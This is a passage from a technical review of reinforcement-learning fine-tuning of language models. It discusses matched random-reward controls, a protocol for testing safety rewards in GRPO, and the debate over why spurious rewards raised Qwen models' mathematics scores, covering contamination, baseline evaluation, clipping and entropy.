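Other algorithms sample only one response per prompt, so they have no groups to permute within. A researcher can instead sort prompts into bins of similar difficulty and shuffle within each bin. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) reviews the statistics of this kind of shuffling, which is only approximately valid and depends on how the researcher draws the bins. The paper therefore tests its own shuffled control empirically, including how much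 deliberately added signal the control can detect.

Ties also affect the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. A tied group produces no gradient from the reward, but it still produces one from the penalty once the model has moved away from the reference model. At a 95% safe rate, about two thirds of the groups in the real run contribute only this penalty gradient. Almost every group in a coin-toss run also contributes a reward gradient, so the same $\beta$ restrains that run less.

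### Step size and distance travelled

Even if both runs take steps of equal size, they will usually travel different distances. In an idealised model where every step has length 1, independent random steps behave like the coin-toss walk described earlier and typically end up about $\sqrt{T}$ from the start after $T$ steps, while steps in a constant direction add up to $T$. After 400 steps, the random run has typically moved about 20 units and the steady one 400.

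A real reward also produces noisy steps, so its run falls somewhere in between. If a share $c$ of each step's length points in a constant direction and the rest is noise at right angles to it, then

$$\text{expected squared distance} = c^2T^2 + (1-c^2)\,T$$

With a steady component a tenth as long as the step ($c = 0.1$) and $T = 400$, the typical distance is about 45 units, more than double what noise alone would cover. At $c = 0.05$, the steady component and the noise contribute about equally. This break-even value is roughly $1/\sqrt{T}$, so weaker signals matter in longer runs.

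A control with matched steps will therefore tend to end closer to the starting model. This difference is part of the effect of the reward's content, which gives the updates a consistent direction. But it leaves open whether any equally large change to the model would have had the same effect on safety. For pure noise to move the model as far as a perfectly steady signal does in 400 steps, the control would need a learning rate 20 times as high or a run of 160,000 steps. Either change would break the match in other respects, and very large steps can make training unstable.

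Most language-model training uses Adam, an optimizer that divides each parameter's average recent gradient by an estimate of that gradient's usual size. If every gradient in a run doubles, the steps stay about the same. Adam therefore largely cancels a difference in reward scale that the policy gradient would preserve. It can also hide the effect of tied groups. If two thirds of the groups in a large batch contribute nothing, the total gradient shrinks but Adam scales it back up, so two runs can take steps of equal size even when very different numbers of groups contribute to the gradient.

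Adam bases each step on a running average of gradients, which with its usual setting covers roughly the last ten. Independent noise partly cancels in this average, so each step is only about 0.23 times as long as it would be with a steady gradient. However, successive steps tend to point the same way because their averages share most of the same gradients, and the distance over a long run still grows with $\sqrt{T}$. The 20-fold difference at 400 steps therefore remains.

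A KL penalty limits both kinds of movement. Suppose it pulls the model back by 1% of its current distance at every step. The random run then levels off at about 7 units. The steady run approaches a limit of 100 units and has reached 98 after 400 steps, so the ratio falls from 20 to about 14. A stronger pull would reduce the ratio further.

How far training moves a model's parameters is a poor guide to how much its behaviour changes. In their experiment with random-token prompts, Mao and colleagues trained only small matrices added to a frozen model. These matrices grew to an average size of 2.10 when the prompt kept the mathematics instruction and 2.30 when it did not, although accuracy hardly changed without the instruction.

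### Matching the KL divergence instead

KL divergence is a more natural measure than distance in parameter space because it depends on a model's outputs. Ono and colleagues use it to compare training methods. In their summarisation experiments with a billion-parameter model, ordinary training performed best at a KL divergence of around 100, then got worse even though the training reward kept rising. Its win rate against human-written summaries averaged 55.8% at the best point of each run and 21.0% at the end. A comparison at equal KL divergence could therefore favour a different method from a comparison at the last step.

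For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance in parameter space. In the idealised model without a penalty, it therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps $T$ for noise and to $T^2$ for a steady signal. A perfectly steady run would reach in 20 steps the KL divergence that a random run reaches in 400, so matching on KL divergence could mean comparing the very beginning of one run with the end of the other.

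The main objection to comparing runs at equal KL divergence is that the divergence is itself a result of training. If the reward's content moves the model further from its starting point, and moving further makes it safer, then matching on KL divergence removes part of the content's effect. This is like testing a weight-loss drug that works by reducing appetite, but comparing only patients who ate the same amount. Selecting only the control runs that moved far enough makes the problem worse, because those runs are unusual and may also differ from the others in safety.

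Two models can have the same KL divergence and still have changed in different ways. One might have changed its greeting in every conversation, while the other changed its answers to a few dangerous requests. Ono and colleagues similarly point out that the KL penalty controls how far a policy moves but not in which direction. The measured divergence also depends on which prompts the researcher averages over. A run can show a small divergence on its training prompts and a large one on the attack prompts used to measure safety.

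The comparison at equal steps and settings should therefore come first, because it captures everything that the reward's content changed. A comparison at equal KL divergence helps answer a narrower question, whether the real reward improves safety more than noise does for the same amount of change. In the earlier example, safety rose from 80% to 92% in the real run and to 88% in the control. Suppose the KL divergence was 0.10 in the real run and 0.02 in the control. If a longer control run reached 0.10 and still scored 88%, the amount of change alone would not explain the real run's other 4 points, but it might if the longer control run scored 92%.

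### What else to hold fixed

Both runs should use the same prompts, in the same order and with the same template. This is difficult when the training program selects prompts during training. Some programs discard groups whose responses all get the same reward and sample replacements. If 95% of responses are safe, these programs discard two thirds of the groups under the real reward and almost none under coin tosses, so the real run trains mostly on prompts that the model sometimes gets wrong. To isolate the reward's effect, the control should reuse the prompts that survived selection in the real run.

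*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) isolates the effect of prompt selection. From each set of 24 candidate prompts, its training program keeps the six whose predicted success rates are closest to one half and two others chosen at random. In the control, the program still fits and records the same predictor but chooses all eight prompts at random.

Group size matters because it changes the noise in the gradient. Mao and colleagues show that when rewards are coin tosses and everything else is equal, the variance of the raw gradient is proportional to $(1-2^{1-G})/G$, where $G$ is the group size. The variance is therefore 1.76 times as large for groups of four as for groups of eight.

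Response length can have a similar effect. Some programs, including Mao and colleagues', average the update over all the tokens in a group. If each token contributes a similar amount of noise, the noise in the average is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for responses of $n$ tokens, so shorter responses make the updates noisier. A model that moves from 300-token answers to 30-token refusals would then receive updates about three times as noisy. Both runs need the same token limit, and researchers should record how response lengths change.

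The optimizer's settings need checking in the code as well as in the reported list. Mao and colleagues used a reference coefficient of 0 with correct rewards and 0.01 with random ones. The term this coefficient multiplies was not a true KL penalty, because its gradient lowers the probability of whatever tokens the model sampled, regardless of the reference model. This effect would average out under idealised sampling, but it may not have in these runs, which sampled only from the most probable tokens. From the checkpoint with 13.5% accuracy, average accuracy rose to about 99% with correct rewards and about 40% with random ones. The difference in coefficients is unlikely to explain a gap that large, but it might explain a gap of a few percentage points.

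Checkpoint selection can change a result without affecting training. Mao and colleagues made 96 random-reward runs on arithmetic, starting from checkpoints in the later phase of a model's original training. In 35 of them, accuracy was at least 50% at one or more of the scheduled evaluations, but only 15 ended at 50% or above. Reporting each run's best checkpoint instead of its last would have more than doubled the number of apparent successes. The real run and the control must use the same selection rule, and both need the same number of seeds, since the best of eight runs will tend to beat the best of four. The evaluation questions should also stay the same across seeds. In an earlier set of experiments by Mao and colleagues, the training seed also determined the evaluation questions, so differences between seeds partly reflected different tests.

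Some quantities are outcomes of training, so researchers can record them but not hold them fixed. The gradient norm, which measures the size of the raw update, can show that a run has become unstable. In one of Chen and colleagues' random-reward runs without clipping, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then fell sharply when the gradients exploded around step 150. Policy entropy measures how spread out the model's choices are, so a fall means its output is becoming more predictable. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* tracks entropy on held-out prompts as well as on prompts like those used in training, which helps show whether a change is general. Adjusting statistically for any of these quantities would raise the same objection as matching on KL divergence.

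### A protocol for a matched run

The following procedure assumes GRPO and a binary safety reward.

1. Before training, choose the safety measure, the evaluation prompts, the number of seeds and the step at which to evaluate. Include tests of harmless requests and general ability.
2. Train with the real reward. Save the order of the prompts and the rewards of every group.
3. Start the control from the same checkpoint. Copy the template, group size, sampling settings, token limit, learning rate, optimizer, clipping threshold and KL penalty, and check that the code computes the penalty in the same way.
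4. For the main control, deal out the saved rewards for each prompt in random order among the control's responses. Add a coin-toss control if the aim is to rule out any use of the safety judge, and set the coin's odds to the starting model's safe rate.
5. On a sample of early batches, compare the share of tied groups, the spread of the advantages and the gradient norm between the real run and the control. Correct any large difference before continuing.
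6. Test whether the experiment can detect a weak signal. For example, leave the real rewards in place in a tenth of the groups and see whether the result differs from the fully shuffled control.
7. Train the control for the same number of steps, pairing each of its seeds with one from the real run.
8. At regular intervals, record the share of tied groups, response length, gradient norm, clipping rate and entropy. Measure KL divergence on both the training prompts and the attack prompts.
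9. Evaluate every run at the chosen step with the same scorer, and report all of them, including any that collapsed.
10. Compare the real run with the control at equal steps first. Report any comparison at equal KL divergence separately, and state how the runs reached that point.

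## Large gains from random rewards in mathematics, and how they were read

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) drew wide attention to random rewards with a simpler experiment than this protocol. In *Spurious Rewards*, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, with correct rewards and then with rewards decided by coin toss. Accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition-style problems, rose by 29.1 percentage points with correct rewards and by 21.4 with random ones. Taken at face value, these results attribute 21.4 points to the training procedure and only 7.7 to the content of the reward. The size of the gain from random rewards was surprising, and it prompted several competing explanations.

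### Five rewards for one model

Shao and colleagues used GRPO without a KL penalty for 300 steps. At each step, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 64 problems from DeepScaleR, a public collection of mathematics problems with answers, and was then updated eight times. All five rewards were either 1 or 0.

The correct reward went to responses whose final answer matched the answer key. For the majority-vote reward, the untrained model answered each training problem 64 times, and its most common answer served as the key. The incorrect reward used only the problems where that answer was wrong, and it went to responses that gave the same wrong answer. The format reward went to any response that put something inside the LaTeX command for a boxed answer, the format specified in the model's standard instructions. A fair coin toss decided the random reward. The untrained model scored 49.4%.

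| Reward | Accuracy after 150 steps | Accuracy after 300 steps | Total gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.2% | 78.5% | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | 76.4% | 76.5% | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | 73.6% | 73.5% | 24.1 |
| Random | 65.0% | 70.8% | 21.4 |
| Format | 71.4% | 63.2% | 13.8 |

The coin-toss reward worked more slowly than the other rewards. The format run lost about eight points in the second half of training, so it would have ranked above the coin-toss run if the study had stopped at step 150, but it ranked below it at step 300.

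The incorrect reward carries plenty of information, though it looks like the most paradoxical of the five. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers are close to the right ones, so the reward reinforces largely sound reasoning. A response also needs a readable final answer to earn it. Some of the "wrong" answers may be right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that one team built a set of labels from a model's "wrong" answers and found that 16.4% of them were correct, because the answer key was incomplete or the checker had missed an equivalent answer. The incorrect run also trained only on problems that the model tended to get wrong, so it differed from the correct run in its prompts as well as its reward.

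A reward decided by coin toss carries no information about whether a response is right. Under GRPO, the responses it penalises are right just as often as those it rewards, so the gains can't be explained by most of the rewarded responses being right.

Shao and colleagues also varied the odds. With a probability of heads of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 or 0.001, accuracy eventually rose by 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. With a probability of zero, which makes the reward constant, the model did not change. The result for 0.001 is remarkable because the chance that a group of 16 contains any rewarded response is only

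$$1 - 0.999^{16} \approx 0.016$$

About one group in each batch of 64 contains a randomly rewarded response. That response gets an advantage of +3.87 and the other fifteen in its group get −0.26, while the remaining 63 groups contribute nothing. Rescaling by an optimizer such as Adam may be why so few rewards were enough to produce gains.

The gains also depended on the test. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is an annual competition, and the benchmark for each year has 30 hard problems. On the 2024 problems, correct rewards added 15.3 points and random coin-toss rewards added 10.2. On the 2025 problems, which are newer than every model's training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the changes from the other rewards ranged from −0.4 to +4.5 points. Shao and colleagues caution that differences of less than about two points may be noise on such a small test.

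### Writing code without running it

Shao and colleagues looked at how the model solved problems to find out what training with random rewards had changed. Before training, 65.0% of its answers to MATH-500 contained Python code. The model could not run the code, so it predicted the output itself. Its accuracy was 60.9% on answers with code and 28.0% on those without. Under random rewards, the share of answers with code rose gradually to 95.6%. Under the other rewards, it reached about 90% within 15 steps, although with correct rewards it later fell as the model became better at reasoning in words.

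A shift towards the more successful style can raise accuracy even if the model gets no better at either. If each style had kept its original accuracy, the new mixture would have scored

$$0.956 \times 60.9\% + 0.044 \times 28.0\% \approx 59.5\%$$

This would account for about 10 of the 21.4 points. The estimate is rough because the problems the model used to solve in words may differ in difficulty from the rest. Shao and colleagues also compared each problem before and after training. Averaged over the five rewards, 58.3% of the gain at step 150 came from problems on which the model switched from words to code.

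They then induced the switch without training, by making the model begin each answer with a sentence saying it would use Python. Accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. Code helps only a model that is good at predicting what the code would print, and the same opening lowered the score of Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose model of the same size, from 41.6% to 22.2%, and that of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

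Code does not explain all of the gains, however. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any response that contained Python, the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the incorrect reward raised its MATH-500 score as much as before. Rewarding the model only for not repeating itself also improved its accuracy. They therefore present code as one example of a useful behavior from earlier training that almost any reward can strengthen. They suggest that random rewards do this because of clipping, which Chen and colleagues dispute.

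### Llama and OLMo

If random rewards mainly strengthen a model's existing habits, they should fail on models that lack useful ones. Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight more models, including four Llama models and two OLMo models. The OLMo models' performance stayed roughly flat under the spurious rewards and improved substantially only with correct ones. The Llama models mostly gained little or got worse. Even for the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, Shao and colleagues claim clear improvements only from the non-random rewards.

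These models' use of code fits the explanation. OLMo2-7B and the instruction-trained Llama models never wrote code on MATH-500. A fine-tuned version of OLMo2-7B wrote code in 98.0% of its answers, but only 21.0% of those were right, compared with 40.0% of its answers without code. Strengthening its tendency to write code would therefore not help.

Shao and colleagues also tested two published training methods on these models, one that rewards agreement with the model's own majority answer and one that trains on a single problem. Both worked well on Qwen models and often failed on the others. The original evidence for such methods came mostly from Qwen models, so some of the gains credited to them may have come from the choice of model.

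### Leaked test problems

Qwen models might also gain because they had already seen the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, checked for this by cutting problems short and asking models to continue them. Given the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly, asking how many values of $n$ make $2^{24}$ a perfect $n$th power, and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B made up a different question.

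The next table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a problem word for word after reading the first 60%.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, but to only 2.0% of the truncated LiveMathBench problems, which appeared after the model. This gap is strong evidence that MATH-500 problems were in its training data. It fits the AIME results of Shao and colleagues, in which spurious rewards helped on the 2024 problems but hardly at all on the 2025 problems.

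Wu and colleagues tested whether random rewards work by leading the model to retrieve leaked answers, since a leak alone does not prove this. They generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, each combining random numbers, fractions, squares and cubes in a chain of 1 to 20 operations. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems with 5 operations, and separately on 700 with 10, and held back 300 of each for testing.

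The answers often have many decimal places, so a reward for exact matches would almost never be earned. They used a graded one instead. For an answer $a$ and a correct value $b$, with $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

If the correct value is 8,586 and the model answers 8,590, it loses the full 0.5 for being off by more than 1 but almost nothing for relative error, so its reward is just under 0.5.

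With this reward, the model improved steadily and eventually exceeded the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. When coin tosses set the reward, training was unstable. The model made small, unreliable gains on the 5-step problems, and these faded on the 10-step problems. Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to learning the answer format. Inverting the reward quickly destroyed performance. They conclude that random rewards succeed on MATH-500 because of contamination, not mathematical ability.

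The experiment does not fully support that conclusion, because the new problems differ from MATH-500 in more than novelty. They require long, exact calculation, whereas MATH-500 covers algebra, geometry, number theory and more. A model may have a good but underused method for competition problems and no such method for ten-step arithmetic. Random rewards would then help with competition problems but not with the arithmetic, even without a leak.

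Wu and colleagues also compared the model's answers before and after training, using a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 1. After random rewards, the overlap was 0.601 on MATH-500 and about 0.25 on the arithmetic problems. They interpret the higher overlap on MATH-500 as a sign of memorised text. But the overlap there was almost as high after correct rewards, at 0.555, and the answers to the arithmetic problems, which are full of long decimals, would probably overlap less even without memorisation.

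*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the mechanism inside the model and describes a switch from reasoning to memorisation that involves particular layers. It treats any question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked. This choice of test cases assumes the contamination explanation, but the model could also have improved on those questions by adopting a better method.

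Other evidence suggests that recall explains at most part of the gains. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B keeps its accuracy on familiar benchmark questions with changed numbers, which a model that had only memorised the answers could not do. Chen and colleagues found gains from random rewards in settings they consider uncontaminated, and Mao and colleagues found them on synthetic problems. Contamination makes MATH-500 a poor benchmark for Qwen models, but random rewards can help even without contamination.

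### An understated starting point

The size of a reported gain also depends on the accuracy measured before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*. They compared each paper's reported accuracy for the untrained model with official figures or standardised evaluations, and found that most of the papers had reported accuracy that was too low. In several cases, the trained model scored below the untrained model when the latter was evaluated properly. They argue that much of the improvement came from learning to handle the evaluation format, and that better prompts or sampling settings could have achieved this without training.

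Under the standardised evaluation, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.3% on MATH-500 before training, about 15 points above the 49.4% that Shao and colleagues reported. If the final accuracies stayed the same, coin-toss rewards would have added only 6.5 points and correct rewards 14.2. But a reader of the critique pointed out that the standardised evaluation might also raise the scores after training by 15 points, which would leave the gains unchanged. Checking this would require running the trained models through that evaluation, and the critics replied that, as far as they knew, those models had not been released.

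Shao and colleagues tested the untrained model with five different prompts, one of which was a passage of "Lorem ipsum", meaningless Latin placeholder text.

| Prompt | Accuracy before training | Answers in a readable format |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| "Math Problem:" | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| From the SimpleRL-Zoo study | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| From the standardised evaluation | 61.6% | 93.1% |
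| Placeholder Latin | 68.8% | 84.1% |

With the placeholder text as its prompt, the untrained model scored within two points of the 70.8% that it reached with the default prompt after 300 steps of training on coin-toss rewards. When Shao and colleagues trained the model with each of the first three prompts, it ended at similar accuracies, although the starting points were almost 14 points apart. This supports the critics, because it means the better prompts gave the model some of the improvement that training would otherwise have produced.

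Readable formatting alone can't explain the effect. The placeholder text raised the share of readable answers by only 5.2 points, so at most 5.2 points of its 19.4-point gain could have come from answers the checker previously couldn't read. Wu and colleagues found a related problem: the chat template, the standard markup around a conversation, sharply lowered the untrained model's accuracy. In their replication, training with coin-toss rewards brought the model to roughly the accuracy it had before training when the template was left out.

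The critique weakens the claim that random rewards taught the model mathematics. It has less effect on the comparison between rewards, because the model trained with correct rewards scored 7.7 points higher than the one trained with random rewards, regardless of the starting score. That gap could still change under a different evaluation, which might raise one trained model's score more than the other's.

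### Fit between model and task

A second team argued that the effect depends on how good the model already is at the task. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, call this "model-task alignment" and measure it by pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. If $c$ of $n$ sampled answers to a problem are correct, they estimate this probability as

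$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

and average it over the problems. With 2 correct answers out of 16, for example, pass@8 is about 77%. A model can therefore have a high pass@k while usually failing on its first attempt. According to the hypothesis, this is the situation in which almost any training signal can bring out the ability.

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 300 steps on mathematics problems and, in separate runs, on logic puzzles. They used a variant of GRPO that discards any group whose responses all receive the same reward. Two of their test sets, the Operation and Counterfactual parts of KOR-Bench, were important for the dispute over contamination. Both models had a high pass@k on these sets, but neither could complete a single truncated problem word for word. The next table gives accuracy on some of the tests, and its last column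 is the accuracy with correct rewards minus the accuracy with coin-toss rewards.

| Model | Test | Before | Coin tosses | Correct rewards | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | MATH-500 | 40.8% | 57.5% | 71.0% | 13.5 |
| Llama | MATH-500 | 32.5% | 26.8% | 38.6% | 11.8 |
| Qwen | Operation | 27.2% | 53.6% | 82.4% | 28.8 |
| Llama | Operation | 60.4% | 69.2% | 76.0% | 6.8 |
| Qwen | SynLogic puzzles | 1.5% | 10.2% | 42.6% | 32.4 |
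| Llama | SynLogic puzzles | 0.8% | 0.0% | 21.0% | 21.0 |
| Qwen | BBH reasoning tasks | 45.2% | 32.7% | 62.7% | 30.0 |
| Llama | BBH reasoning tasks | 38.6% | 32.1% | 49.1% | 17.0 |

Random rewards raised scores on Operation, a test with no sign of a leak, in both a Llama model and a Qwen model. *Mirage or Method?* presents this result as a direct reply to the contamination explanation.

The paper's explanation fits most of the results but not all. On SynLogic, where the paper classes Qwen's alignment as weak, Qwen gained 8.7 points from coin-toss rewards. On BBH, also classed as weak, Qwen started with higher accuracy than on Operation but still lost 12.5 points. The paper sets no pass@k threshold that would predict such cases.

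The gains on Operation may also come partly from something simpler that all the runs shared, such as practice with the style of the puzzles. Llama gained 8.8 points with coin-toss rewards, 9.6 with rewards for incorrect answers and 8.4 with rewards for correct formatting. Such different rewards would be unlikely to produce nearly equal gains without a common cause.

The results also don't fully fit the explanation that random rewards raise accuracy by increasing the use of code. Qwen2.5-7B, unlike Qwen2.5-Math-7B, is less accurate when it writes code. Random-reward training increased the share of its MATH-500 answers that used code from 89.1% to 94.2%, yet its accuracy rose by 16.7 points. Some other change must have outweighed the effect of using more code. Llama also improved on Operation, where it used no code before or after random-reward training.

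### The claim and the stronger reading

In their online announcement, Shao and colleagues contrasted the result with the "conventional wisdom" that good training needs high-quality supervision, and emphasised that the model had made "massive" gains with "completely random or incorrect rewards". Early readers could easily have concluded that the reward doesn't matter in this kind of training.

*Spurious Rewards* makes the narrower claim that random rewards can produce large gains in certain models, probably by bringing out abilities from earlier training, and it advises researchers to test new methods on several model families. In the abstract of the February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues warn more explicitly that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". A summary for general readers, published with the conference version,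 also recommends spurious rewards as "diagnostic controls".

The OLMo results contradict the stronger reading, that the training procedure is enough by itself to produce large gains. Those models were trained with the same procedure and data, but they improved substantially only when the rewards were correct, not when they were random.

In the leak-free arithmetic test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had gained 21.4 points from coin-toss rewards, improved reliably on new problems only with correct rewards. Even if OLMo is a weak model with little to bring out, this result counts against the view that the reward is unimportant for stronger models. It does so whatever the reason coin tosses failed, so the argument doesn't depend on the disputed claim that contamination explains the gains on MATH-500.

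The results in *Mirage or Method?* support the same conclusion. Correct rewards beat coin tosses in all 22 combinations of model and test, though in a few cases by less than two points. On MATH-500, correct rewards raised Qwen's accuracy by 30.2 points and Llama's by 6.1, but coin tosses raised Qwen's accuracy too, while lowering Llama's. The gap between correct rewards and coin tosses was 13.5 points for Qwen and 11.8 for Llama. Most of the apparent difference between the models therefore came from how they responded to the training procedure, although the comparison is imperfect because discarding tied groups selects different problems under each reward.

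## How updates on random rewards can change a model

On MATH-500, coin-toss rewards raised Qwen's accuracy and lowered Llama's, although the raw updates from such rewards cancel on average. Part of the training program may prevent this cancellation and push every run slightly in the same direction. Alternatively, the updates may cancel on average, but each run still changes the model because a random walk rarely ends where it began. Repeating the run with different seeds can help distinguish these explanations, because a steady push should give similar results each time, while a random walk should give scattered ones.

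### How clipping could favour likely responses

Shao and colleagues suspected that clipping was changing the model. Their program made eight updates on each batch of responses, so the ratio $\rho$ of a token's current probability to its old one could differ from 1 after the first update.

Suppose the ratio has drifted above 1.2, the upper limit when the threshold $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. If the coin tosses give the response a positive advantage, the program would normally push the token's probability up further, but clipping blocks that push. If the advantage is negative, the downward push goes through. The two cases no longer cancel, and the average push is downward. Below 0.8 the opposite happens, because clipping blocks the downward pushes and lets the upward ones through. Shao and colleagues derive the expected gradient for a single token:

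$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta J] = \begin{cases} +\mu\,\nabla_\theta \rho & \text{if } \rho < 1-\varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon \le \rho \le 1+\varepsilon \\ -\mu\,\nabla_\theta \rho & \text{if } \rho > 1+\varepsilon \end{cases}$$

Here $\mu$ is the probability of a positive advantage times its average size. The derivation assumes the advantage is independent of the ratio, which is reasonable if each response is used in only one of the eight updates.

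Clipping pulls each probability back towards its value at the start of the round, but it can favour likely tokens because no probability can exceed 1. If a token starts at 0.85, clipping pushes it up when it falls below 0.68, but would push it down only above 1.02, which it can't reach. If a token starts at 0.02, clipping pushes it down above 0.024 and up below 0.016. Shao and colleagues argue that likely tokens therefore gain probability over many rounds, so the model relies increasingly on its existing habits. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the most useful of these habits is writing code.

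In the Interconnects newsletter post *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, Nathan Lambert, a co-author of the paper, connects this idea to earlier work on training with correct rewards. In that work, a model's responses to the same prompt became nearly identical, which the researchers attributed to the upper clipping limit holding back unlikely tokens. Lambert adds that the mechanism can raise scores only if the model's habits already work well.

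A rough calculation suggests that the push on likely tokens is rare. To take a token's probability from 0.85 down to 0.68, its logit (the raw score from which the model computes the probability) must fall by 0.98 relative to the alternatives. Taking a token from 0.02 up to 0.024 requires a change of 0.19, and taking it down to 0.016 requires 0.23. Most clipping should therefore affect unlikely tokens, where it limits both increases and decreases. These tokens reach the upper limit slightly sooner than the lower one, which gives them a small net push downward. The direction agrees with the hypothesis, but the effect looks weak.

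Shao and colleagues tested the idea by training without clipping. The average probability of the sampled tokens stayed roughly level, whereas it rose during training with clipping. In their main comparison, which lasted about 650 steps, only the run with clipping showed increases in both code use and accuracy.

Comparing runs with and without clipping does not fully isolate its effect. In two of the three ways of avoiding clipping, the researchers changed the batch sizes so that each batch produced only one update. Those runs made an eighth as many updates, so a random walk with steps of equal size would have gone only about a third as far. The third way, deleting the clipping step from the code, kept the number of updates the same. Across several seeds, these runs were erratic, and some reached high accuracy. Clipping is therefore not necessary for a gain, although it may make one more likely.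 The clipped runs gained 15 to 20 points at all four non-zero probabilities of reward, which favours a steady push over a random walk.

### The case against clipping

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same data, learning rate, group size and clipping threshold. Clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%. They also split the training objective into an unclipped term and a correction due to clipping, and proved that, for their settings, the unclipped term is at least 17 times as large as the correction.

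That ratio compares the sizes of the terms but ignores their direction. The unclipped terms cancel on average, but the clipping terms might not. In the idealised walk described earlier, a steady component outweighs the noise after $T$ steps if its share of each step exceeds about $1/\sqrt{T}$. The 300 steps in *Spurious Rewards* contained 2,400 updates, so a share of about 2% would have been enough. A ratio of 17 allows a share of almost 6%, if the sizes of the terms carry over to the sizes of the updates. The theorem therefore shows that clipping contributes little to any one update, but not that its effect stays small over a whole run.

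The training runs are stronger evidence against clipping as the cause of the gains. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B often rose when Chen and colleagues switched clipping off, and sometimes fell when they left it on. They also tried stricter thresholds of 0.15 and 0.1, with six runs at each. Some runs failed to improve, and the successful ones ended at about 70% whatever the threshold. If clipping caused the gains, one would expect stricter clipping to increase them.

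Successful runs might end at a similar level even without a steady push, because random updates have little effect on a habit once it is nearly universal. An update can favour code over words only if a group contains both. If the model uses code 65% of the time on every problem, almost every group of 16 responses contains both styles. At 95.6%, the share that Shao and colleagues measured after random-reward training, only about half do, and at 99% only 15% do. A run that happens to drift into a habit will therefore tend to keep it, whether the habit is useful or bad.

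### Clipping and entropy

Chen and colleagues found that clipping does have a consistent effect on policy entropy, which they define as

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log \pi(y \mid x)$$

A choice between two equally likely responses has an entropy of 0.69. If one has a probability of 88%, the entropy is 0.37.

An approximation from earlier work predicts that random rewards leave entropy unchanged. It relates the change in entropy to whether likely responses earn higher advantages than unlikely ones, and under random rewards they do not. But the approximation covers only first-order effects and assumes no clipping. Chen and colleagues derive the next term for training without clipping, where $\eta$ is the step size and $G$ the group size:

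$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{H}(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \mathcal{H}(\pi_{\text{old}})\right] \approx -\frac{1-2^{1-G}}{G}\,\Phi(\pi_{\text{old}})\,\eta^2$$

The quantity $\Phi$ depends on how lopsided the distribution is. For two responses with probabilities $\beta$ and $1-\beta$,

$$\Phi = 1 + (1-2\beta)\log\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

This is positive when $\beta$ lies between 0.176 and 0.824, and negative outside that range. So on average, random updates make a choice more settled if it was open, but less settled if it was already nearly settled.

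The earlier example of a model that refuses with probability 88% shows why. One step up raises the probability to 95%, where the entropy is 0.19, and one step down lowers it to 73%, where the entropy is 0.58. These entropies average 0.39, slightly higher than the starting value of 0.37. Starting at 50%, a step in either direction lowers the entropy from 0.69 to 0.58.

To see which case applies to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the researchers sampled 64 responses to each of 500 training questions and estimated $\Phi$ for each question. It was negative for 358 questions, so the formula predicts that entropy will rise on most of them. Entropy did rise when they trained without clipping, but it fell steadily when they used clipping. Chen and colleagues describe clipping as regularisation that keeps steps small and makes the model more deterministic, without adding information about which answers are good.

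They also found that changes in entropy do not reliably predict changes in accuracy. On the DeepScaleR problems, accuracy could rise whether entropy rose or fell. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder problems from past AIME competitions, accuracy fluctuated over 20 passes through the data and improved little. With clipping, the model could become more certain while its accuracy got worse, because greater certainty helps only when the responses that become more probable are good ones. Without clipping, entropy rose, and accuracy improved in some runs and fell in others.

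### Why stronger models might benefit

Chen and colleagues conclude that random rewards are more likely to help a model that already solves most of its training problems. Their argument compares coin tosses with correct rewards within one group. If $n_c$ of the $G$ responses are correct, correct rewards put them above the group average by a combined total of $n_c(1-n_c/G)$. The researchers define the damage $\Delta$ as the part of this total that coin tosses lose, and show that

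$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \frac{n_c\,(G-n_c)}{G}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\Delta) = \frac{n_c\,(G-n_c)}{4G}$$

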